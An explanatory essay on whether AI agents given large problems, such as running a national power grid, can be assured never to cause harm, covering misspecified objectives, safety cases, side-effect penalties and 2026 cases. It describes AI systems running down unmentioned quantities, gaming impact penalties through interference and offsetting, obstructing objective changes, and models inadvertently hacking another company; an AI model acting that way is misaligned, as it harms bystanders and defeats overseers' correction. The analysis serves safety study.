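# Can AI systems be assured never to cause harm when they are given large problems?

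## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. In this field, assurance means justified confidence that a system meets a stated safety claim, based on evidence that outsiders can check. Demand for assurance has grown as AI systems have moved from answering questions to running code, sending messages and operating other software, and as people have begun to give them problems that take many steps to solve. For example, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that help manage the electricity grid and support its operators in real time. People who give a system a problem of that size let it decide most of how to solve it. Whether they can be sure that it will never cause harm along the way depends heavily on what "sure" means, and people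 who ask for safety often mean quite different things by "safety".

### Agents, objectives and policies

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition, so researchers usually require more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that runs in a closed loop, in which it takes in observations, keeps track of the current state, selects an action, carries it out, and adjusts its later actions to the result. This definition excludes a script that runs the same steps whatever happens and a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

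The objective is what the loop works toward. An international standard reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI system as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives". Objectives do come from people, but this description leaves out a step. People state what they want in words, which usually have to be turned into a number for training.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) sets out the standard scheme for electricity grids. At time t the agent observes a state s (which lines are connected and how much power each one carries) and takes an action a. The grid then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training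 searches for the policy that maximizes one number, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A blackout lowers the sum of rewards only if someone defined the reward that way, and anything the reward omits has no effect on which policy scores highest. A policy also covers every state, including states no one has ever observed. A claim that an agent is safe is therefore a claim about what its policy does across all situations, most of which lie in the future.

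### Why nobody writes the behaviour line by line

Developers of present AI systems write a training procedure, and the training produces the system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages. In pre-training, a neural network (layers of simple connected units) processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples and using reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as correct code. Finally, they add scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act.

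The policy is stored in the weights, so no engineer can find a line of code that determines when the system may disconnect a transmission line. Engineers can still put hand-written rules around the learned policy. In most of the grid controllers that van der Sar and colleagues review, a rule keeps the policy idle until a transmission line gets close to its limit, often at about 95% of it. This rule restricts when the policy acts, but does much less to restrict which action it selects.

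### One instruction at three sizes

Suppose the owner of an office block gives an AI agent one instruction, to cut the building's electricity losses. These losses are energy that turns to waste heat in wires and equipment. A wire with resistance R that carries a current I wastes power equal to I²R. Delivering power P at voltage V takes a current of roughly P/V, so the loss is about P²R/V². The loss falls if demand has fewer peaks, the current spreads over more wires, or the voltage goes up.

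In one building, the agent can change when the heating and cooling run and which machines stay on overnight. Software that adjusts heating and cooling is already in use in commercial buildings, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. If the agent makes a mistake, the tenants are cold or a circuit breaker trips. A caretaker could write down nearly every setting the agent controls and put each one back by hand.

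Now the agent is told to cut electricity losses in a city. It can shift when thousands of households use power (one of RAND's examples is a washing machine that waits for the evening), reroute current between neighbourhoods and change the voltage at local transformers. Some of these actions affect people who never gave the instruction. RAND's researchers warn of a system that diverts power away from older, less efficient homes because this improves the grid's overall performance.

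The last words could change again, to "cut electricity losses across the national grid." The instruction would be as short as before, but the agent could now connect and disconnect transmission lines, raise or lower the output of power stations, charge and discharge large batteries, and rearrange the connections inside substations, the nodes where lines meet. In the simulator that most of this research uses, each substation has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Each of these elements can go on either bar, so every additional element doubles the number of arrangements. A substation with 17 elements has up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, arrangements if those that differ only by swapping the two bars are counted as one.

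Van der Sar and colleagues count the rearrangements open to an agent in a single step. A simulated grid with 14 substations allows between 150 and 178, depending on the version; one with 36 substations allows 66,810; and one with 118 allows about 73,000. (The last increase is small because a few densely connected substations account for most of the total.) Each step lasts five minutes, so an hour on the 36-substation grid allows roughly 10⁵⁸ possible sequences, ignoring the waiting time before the same substation can change again. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) treats this growth as a basic obstacle to training, and many grid researchers respond by cutting the list of permitted actions to a few hundred. This makes the agent easier to train and check, but potentially less useful, because it removes options that might have saved the most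 energy.

One way to reduce losses is to raise the voltage. The upper limit on the 400-kilovolt network is 420 kilovolts in Portugal and 435 in Spain. By the formula above, sending the same power over the same wire at 435 kilovolts instead of 420 loses about 7% less. A reward based only on low losses would therefore favour policies that keep lines near their upper voltage limit. The limit exists because generators disconnect themselves when the voltage rises too far.

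### Accident and misuse

Someone can also make a grid fail deliberately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse, where a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, from harm that no user asked for. Its example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. Access controls, security against theft and detection of hostile users are remedies for misuse, and they assume an adversary outside the system. The question of assurance for large problems is about what can go wrong even when the people involved are honest and their goal is legitimate.

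Accidental harm here includes both mistakes and misalignment, because in both cases no person set out to cause the harm. Shah and colleagues call it a mistake when the system causes harm that could not be predicted from the information it had. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line that was due for maintenance, which burns out the line and causes an outage. They call it misalignment when the system "knows" that its action will cause harm the developer did not intend. They use "knows" in a very broad sense that includes a bias picked up in training.

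Some accidents cannot be traced to a single system. In simulations that RAND describes, a power grid's performance began to slip as more of its operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, and those without it struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. Even good assurance about one agent would not have covered this problem.

Shah and colleagues expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they leave mistakes out of their plan. But their concern is harm that damages humanity as a whole. A blackout across one or two countries presumably falls short of that, so a grid operator can conclude little from their optimism.

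### Probability and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A recent blackout shows how bad the harm could be in the grid example. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, traces it to a combination of factors, none of them an AI system. Earlier that day, operators had damped a series of oscillations in the grid. Their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Then, starting at 12:32:57, about 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnected in three large steps over 20 seconds, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the sequence began, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Equipment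 that could have absorbed the excess was available, but staff had to connect it by hand and did not have time.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* gives seven confirmed deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. The full toll is less certain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval from −35 to 330, so the national figure is compatible with no increase. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, with an estimated 94 extra deaths and an interval from 63 to 125. Their monitoring system cannot attribute any of these deaths to a cause.

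The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. In an invented example, an agent in one office block cuts the power to 500 people for an hour once a year, which is 500 person-hours of outage a year. An agent on a national grid has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a ten-hour blackout for 50 million people. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 10 × 50,000,000, or 500,000 person-hours a year. The rarer event carries a thousand times the expected harm, and the gap is probably wider, since a hospital can run on batteries for one hour more easily than for ten.

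Small yearly probabilities also add up over time and across countries. ENTSO-E has member operators from 36 countries (ENTSO-E, 2026). If each country ran one such agent for 30 years, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one national blackout would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 66%. If they all ran copies of the same agent, failures would not be independent, and a shared fault could cause blackouts in several countries at once.

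Governments already reason along these lines. The British Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, an entry in the national risk register, rates the impact of a grid failure as 5 out of 5, or "catastrophic", and its likelihood as low. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power. The Record, a news site, reports that "low" here means 1–5%, whereas the likelihood of a radiation release from one of the country's own nuclear power stations is below 0.2%. A failure rate of a few per cent would be acceptable for a washing machine, because its failure does little harm.

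### "Never", a bound, and a safety case

The strictest demand the operator of a national grid might make before letting the agent start is that it must never cause a blackout. Read literally, this means that no blackout follows from the agent's actions in any sequence of states that can occur under the policy π. (Defining "follows from" requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is part of defining harm.) A single counterexample refutes the claim, even a purely theoretical one. What the claim covers depends mostly on which sequences count as ones that "can occur". Grid engineers already work to an absolute rule called N-1, under which the grid must stay secure after any one component fails. The rule covers only a list of single failures, so it leaves out events like the Iberian blackout, which several factors caused together.

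A bound on harm is a weaker requirement. The operator chooses a limit, say one in 10,000, and wants it shown that, under stated assumptions, the probability of the agent causing a blackout in any year stays below that limit. With 36 such agents at that limit, the chance of at least one blackout over 30 years would still be about 10%. A blackout would be strong evidence against the bound, though it would not strictly refute it, because rare events do occur. Someone who had considered yearly probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100 equally likely should, after a blackout in the first year, favour the higher one by a hundred to one. If the assumptions fail, for instance because the grid has changed since the analysis, the bound no longer applies, even if the mathematics is correct.

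A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the grid agent, the argument might be as follows. The agent has no access to the protection settings of generators. Separate hardware rejects any command that would take a line past its limit. An engineer confirms every change to the voltage range. In simulation the agent caused fewer overloads than human operators did, and the country already accepts the risk that human operators pose. A safety case may include a bound as evidence, but it can also rely on judgement where no number is available. Critics can challenge it before anything has gone wrong, by finding a gap between two steps or by disputing the last one. They could dispute the last step here because people may well refuse to accept from a machine a risk that they accept from human operators.

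The three demands differ in strength. A proof of "never" would satisfy any bound, and a sufficiently low bound would take an operator most of the way to a safety case, but a safety case does not imply a bound, and a bound does not imply "never". Each demand must also require the agent to do its job. Otherwise, the operator could ensure that the agent never causes a blackout by switching it off, which would save no electricity.

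## Why larger problems save work and widen the possible damage

An operator who leaves the agent switched on does so because it saves work, and much of the work it saves is that of choosing and checking the means. This makes the saving hard to separate from the danger. The argument has four premises:

1. Handing over a whole problem saves work because people no longer specify the means.
2. The more means they leave open, the more ways the system has to affect things that nobody mentioned.
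3. Larger problems need wider access and more resources.
4. The people who saved the work can no longer foresee the plan or check it in time.

If all four hold, the possible damage grows with the work saved. The argument concerns the worst a system could do and leaves open how likely that is.

### Wiener's factory and Minsky's servants

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, because it adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of the game. Wiener inferred that when machines are programmed this way, their operators no longer understand many of the steps by which they reach conclusions. The operators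 may have a working switch but lack the information to know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position.

Wiener added that a machine can finish its task before anyone has understood what it is doing, so that criticism comes too late. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have checked his warehouse at any time in those six months, so the example is better evidence that people can fail to understand what a machine is doing than that they lack the time to stop it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

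Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, came closer to the whole argument in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984). He expected people to stop writing programs step by step. They would convey what they wanted through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would do the rest. He warned that it is always dangerous to give up the responsibility of understanding how one's wishes will come true. He wrote that exposure to accidents grows with the "range of possible methods we leave to those servants", and that it may be too late when we find out that the programs misread what people wanted.

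That passage covers the work saved, the means left open and the late discovery, but not the need for wider access. Both men relied heavily on stories, including the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Commands and wishes are carried out literally in these stories because the plot requires it, so the stories are poor evidence about machines and the premises need other support.

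### What people save, and what they still have to do

A large grid can be rearranged in tens of thousands of ways at every step. An engineer who wrote down the right rearrangement for every situation would not need the agent. Handing over the whole problem lets the engineer replace that work with one line of instruction.

The net saving is smaller than this suggests. Delegating a problem saves the work of finding and carrying out a solution, but someone still has to state the goal and check the result. Stating the goal can be hard. Minsky thought people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but can't express it, because their goals are themselves ambiguous. A grid owner who wants lower losses has probably never decided how much saved energy would justify a slightly higher risk of a power cut at a hospital. Someone has to decide this before an agent can pursue the goal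 properly.

Checking the result can also take a lot of work, and operators can skip it. Until something goes wrong, handing over a problem saves the most work for operators who spend the least effort thinking about the goal and checking the result.

### Things nobody mentioned

Giving a system more means adds to its options without removing any, so its worst possible outcome is at least as bad as before. How likely that outcome is depends on how the system chooses. An agent that picks the plan with the highest score may avoid harmful plans or favor them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which it favors them.

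In their model, a state of the world is a list of L quantities that people care about, such as energy saved or security of supply. People always prefer more of each, so their utility U rises with every quantity. A constraint limits which states are feasible, so past some point more of one quantity means less of another. No quantity can fall below its floor. People give the system an objective that depends on only J of the quantities, where J is less than L, and the system raises this objective as far as the constraint allows.

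Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned quantity has reached its floor. Suppose an unmentioned quantity were still above its floor. The system could lower it a little, use the room this frees under the constraint to raise a mentioned quantity, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This holds even if the system has no malice and no representation of the quantity it is running down.

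This may not do much harm if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility u, however low, full optimization eventually takes people below u, whichever quantities they mentioned, provided that an unmentioned quantity has a low enough floor. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, compact means that a big enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Fairly strong diminishing returns are sufficient, meaning that each quantity yields less and less value for the resources it uses, with the yield falling towards zero.

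A hypothetical power grid with two quantities, energy saved and security margin, meets these conditions. The agent's objective includes only energy saved, but the value to people is the sum of both. The first unit of energy saved uses up 0.1 units of margin, and each further unit uses up twice as much as the one before.

| Energy saved (the agent's score) | Change in security margin | Value to people |
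|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −3.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | −6.3 | −0.3 |
| 8 | −25.5 | −17.5 |
| 10 | −102.3 | −92.3 |

The score rises in every row, while the value to people peaks at about four units and is negative by six. An operator who looked only at the first few months would correctly conclude that the agent was doing well. If the margin could fall no lower than −6.3, the final loss would be 0.3, and a lower floor would allow a larger loss.

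Adding the security margin to the objective would fix this case, but only because the case involves just two quantities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example with four quantities, in which a system recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only two of these into the objective. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below its starting level.

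The theorem assumes that the system never stops optimizing, that its objective never changes, and that more of each quantity mentioned in the objective is always better. An agent told to save 3% and then stop would break the first assumption. The theorem also doesn't account for how many means are left open to the system. In this model, the damage comes from a gap in the objective combined with enough reach to exploit it, and a wider range of means gives the system more reach. An agent that controls only an office thermostat has the same gap in its objective as one that runs the national grid, but it can barely reduce the country's security margin.

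An objective that leaves nothing out can also cause damage if it gives something the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that receives a large reward for reaching its goal and, by mistake, a small one for a state that is only a step towards it. In the main example, a reward one twentieth as large is enough to keep the system at the intermediate step. Reaching the goal gives a larger immediate reward, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. Similarly, a grid agent with a small bonus for full batteries might hoard charge that the grid needs.

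### Would a more capable system know what people meant?

Minsky's servants were supposed to understand intentions, and today's language models infer a good deal that users leave unsaid. A model told to cut a building's electricity losses would probably not suggest cutting power to the fire alarms, even though the instruction doesn't mention them. If making systems more capable brings J closer to L, handing them larger problems may become safer.

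Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. His evidence was weak, since he only supposed that clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman owners.

Other replies are stronger. A system can predict that people would object to a plan and still give the objection no weight when it scores the plan, which is close to what Shah and colleagues mean by misalignment. If Minsky was right that goals are ambiguous, people don't always have a complete set of intentions for a system to infer. And under the theorem's assumptions, a system that has inferred 99 of the 100 quantities people care about can still reduce the last one to its minimum.

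The objection still weakens claims about how likely harm is. Real systems stop, ask questions and receive new instructions, and a system that captures most of what people care about may cause little damage before then. How often agents damage things nobody mentioned has to be measured. A better understanding of people's intentions could support a low upper limit on harm, but not the claim that a system will never cause any.

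### Access, resources and damage from the search

Damage can occur while a system searches for a solution, when the solution takes effect, or later, when people use the solution for something else. Wide access and large resources matter most during the search.

In a well-known and extreme thought experiment, a machine's only objective is to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, is true. More computing power raises its chance of success, and the objective gives no weight to other uses of the planet, so the machine seizes the Earth's resources and turns them into computers. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, human life is an unmentioned quantity, and its lowest possible value is extinction. People usually credit the scenario to Minsky, though *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that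 it "possibly" began with him. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, recounted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the machine converts the whole solar system.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. They had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments that he was increasingly unable to follow. The work caused no physical damage.

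This refutes the idea that a problem so difficult demands enormous reach. One mathematician, a language model and proof-checking software settled the hypothesis after it had resisted mathematicians for 167 years. A solution can be hard to find even when a system needs little access to the world to find it or carry it out. On a power grid, harder problems tend to require more access, because nobody can reroute a country's electricity without control of its lines, but in mathematics they need not. The proof also shows that a system can be capable enough to settle the hypothesis without grabbing resources to do so.

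This success is much weaker evidence about the machine in the thought experiment. That machine works alone, has a single objective and runs short of computing power. Claude worked with a person who chose the direction, and the search succeeded with the resources available. The success doesn't show what the same system would have done if the proof had needed a thousand times more computing and nobody had been watching.

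Failures on larger problems would be more informative. But a system that persists with a task that seems impossible has already tried the approaches its developers expected, and what it tries next is more likely to affect outsiders. Existing models can cause such harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

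Even on the grid, an operator could have the agent work entirely in a simulator and give engineers a list of switching operations to carry out. The agent would then have no way to damage the real grid during the search, but the engineers would have to decide whether to trust the list.

### Checking a plan that nobody can follow

The Riemann proof seriously challenges the premise that people cannot check work they did not do themselves. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. Yet members of the Lean community confirmed within a day that it is correct. Two independent tools established that the theorem proved was the standard Riemann hypothesis,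 and separate programs then checked the proof.

Much of this success comes from the nature of the problem. The hypothesis is a short, exact statement, unlike "cut losses and harm nobody". A proof also stays the same while people examine it, but a grid keeps changing, and the Iberian blackout unfolded in less than half a minute. Finally, Lean checks only the finished proof and would have accepted it even if the search had damaged somebody's computers.

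Wiener predicted that people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished. Mathematicians are now in that position, as they try to turn the 17 million lines into an explanation that people can follow. The delay is harmless for a theorem, but if a plan is already running on a power grid, engineers could learn why the voltage rose only after a blackout.

People could instead check while the system works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that people can review the state of the world at regular intervals, then replace the objective or switch the system off. In the worst case these reviews don't help, because the system might, for a tiny gain in score, destroy a great deal of something its objective leaves out. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once and get no benefit from it.

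The result improves if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers a quantity left out of the objective only as far as it must to raise one that is included. People can then choose as the objective whatever currently yields the most value for the resources it uses, let the system run briefly, and choose again. Each round leaves them better off, until the quantities they could choose next yield no more than those already in the objective. On the invented grid, an operator who reviewed the agent after every unit of energy saved would stop it at about four units, while one who reviewed it after every ten would find a value of −92.3.

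This remedy works only if the system changes the world slowly relative to how often people review it and does not obstruct people who want to change its objective. The first condition is Wiener's point about speed in mathematical form. Frequent reviews also leave the operator with more work, and splitting a problem into parts that people can check is one attempt to reduce it.

An alternative that needs fewer reviews is to have the system keep every unmentioned quantity exactly as it was. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain to people. But someone must get the system to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed.

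### When the solution does the damage

A correct solution can be dangerous even when the search for it is harmless, as two sets of results in cryptography showed in late 2026. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a quick way to solve one of these problems is also a way to break a code.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that in theory speeds up attacks on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The speedup appears only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

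The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside researchers, called the scale of the attack "galactic", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the number of quantum operations needed has at least 302 digits. Even so, the panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine methods based on different mathematics. NIST reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in those standards on 3 December, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

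The more worrying findings are unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

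The US National Security Agency described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the White House's cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports both assessments, as well as bitcoin's fall to its lowest price in two years.

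Other people began to bear costs before any known attack. OpenAI and Anthropic moved up their plans to replace their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, and NIST announced that it would retire older methods faster. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* estimates that the change will cost an ordinary organization 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. When a speaker at a conference on the subject asked who had an emergency plan in case AI broke either of two widely used kinds of encryption, nobody raised a hand.

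Whether all this counts as damage is debatable. The weaknesses had always existed, as the two companies point out, and finding them early gives defenders time. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan argues that people would trust cryptography more only if the best AI models tried to break it. Many organizations needed to replace their encryption anyway because of quantum computers. If a hostile government would otherwise have found the same weaknesses and kept them secret, the discovery may well have left the public better off.

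Either way, the case does not fit the four premises well. The models did not need control over banks or websites to find something that affects both. They also did not misread an instruction, since the companies were testing what their models could do in cryptography and the models found weaknesses. A model that could only write text to one researcher would have posed the same problem. Tighter limits on the search would have made little difference, and the remaining safeguard was that a few people could decide whom to tell.

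### Later uses of a harmless solution

The consequences also depend on how people use a solution. In a joint statement reported in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the US agencies expect the cryptographic abilities of the latest models to come into widespread use, including by criminals and foreign adversaries. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method becomes available. Better encryption can limit such misuse.

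Honest people can misapply a solution too. Suppose the grid agent finds a switching plan that works well in a mild April. The operators keep it because it has caused no trouble, but in August, when air conditioners change where the power flows, it overloads a line. The search was safe and the plan was good when the engineers approved it, but they had checked it only for April conditions.

Some of the alarm about the Riemann proof is also about later use. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He does not claim that the search itself did any damage. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics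 and coding. Checking the proof again cannot settle this disagreement, because the proof is correct in either case.

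## What a side effect is and how it can be measured

A side effect is a change a system causes that isn't part of the result people asked for. Breaking a vase while crossing a room is a side effect, and so is slightly warming the room. Most side effects harm nobody, but a system that caused very few would have few chances to do harm by accident. Researchers have worked on limiting side effects since the 1990s, first by listing what a machine must leave alone and later by measuring how much it changes.

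### Listing what to leave alone

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) asks how a real program could obey such a law. In one of its examples, a road robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent brings disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

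Weld and Etzioni's agents used a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They gave it two new kinds of instruction. A "dont-disturb" instruction names a condition, and wherever that condition is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. A "restore" instruction lets the plan make a condition false temporarily, as long as it is true again by the end. Dont-disturb instructions take priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore instructions. The agent would therefore refuse to free disk space if the only way was to delete files that had no backup, but it would leave a file uncompressed if the goal required it.

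Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect conflicts with a constraint, the planner must either find a way around the conflict, for example by copying a file to tape before deleting it, or reject the action. The check is fast, and it guarantees that the plan will never violate a listed constraint, provided that the agent knows the initial state completely, its actions have predictable effects and nothing else changes the world. None of these assumptions holds for a power grid, and even where they all hold, the guarantee covers only the constraints that somebody thought to list.

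*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, focused on the second difficulty. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase, for example, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" for programmers to write a penalty for each. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing impact in general instead, with a penalty that designers might define or a system might learn. They were hopeful because side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. They also pointed out that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, but a penalty on all impact would discourage it anyway.

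### Putting a price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline state used for comparison. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the weight β sets how heavily deviation is penalized. An agent should walk round a vase if doing so takes only a second longer, because the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the value of that second. An agent told to make an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

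Designers have mostly chosen among three baselines. The starting state is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

They must also choose d. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. If γ is 1 and the world is predictable, R is simply 1 when the agent can get there and 0 when it cannot. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set S:

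d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving a chair is almost zero, because the agent can move it back.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximizes

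R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The weight λ has the same role as β. Damage to a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have written down. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough in their tests.

### Three bad incentives in one small room

An invented example, adapted from the test worlds of Krakovna and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter. A room contains a vase, a plate of sushi and two ornaments. The vase and the sushi are on a conveyor belt. At step 5 the vase will fall off the end and break, and a diner will eat the sushi. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

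Each of the four things is either intact or gone, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible states, ignoring the agent's own position. The agent can destroy a thing but cannot bring it back, so with k things intact it can reach 2ᵏ states. The deviation is the difference between the number of states the agent can reach now and the number it could reach from the baseline, divided by 16, counting gains as well as losses. The weight β is 10.

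| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase and leaves the diner alone | −30 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Saves the vase and takes the sushi away | 50 | −70 | 42.5 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back so that it breaks at step 7 | −65 | 45 | 45 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent scores highest by taking the diner's food. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can reach 8 states instead of 16, so it loses 5 points a step for 16 steps. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "interference" for this behavior, in which the agent prevents an event that is not its concern.

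With the inaction baseline, the agent scores best if it undoes its own work, which is called offsetting. If it had done nothing, the vase would be in pieces, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses 2.5 points a step. By putting the vase back on the belt, the agent keeps the 50 points and is penalized for only two steps.

The stepwise baseline favours the behaviour people wanted. The agent is penalised once for saving the vase, because saving it changes what will happen, and would be penalised again for putting it back. For this to work, the agent has to predict what would follow from each action if it then did nothing, because at the moment it lifts the vase, the vase would not yet have broken even if the agent had left it alone.

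The third bad incentive comes from the choice of d. Some earlier methods penalized an agent only for making the baseline state unreachable. Suppose the agent must break one of two ornaments to get to the vase and can save a step by breaking both. Once it breaks the first, the baseline is unreachable and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking the second adds nothing. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.5 for breaking one ornament and 0.75 for breaking both. This is a limited improvement, because each further loss adds half as much as the one before. In a room full of vases, breaking the tenth would add less than a thousandth of the maximum. Attainable utility avoids this if designers supply a separate goal for each vase, but that again requires them to make a list.

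### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

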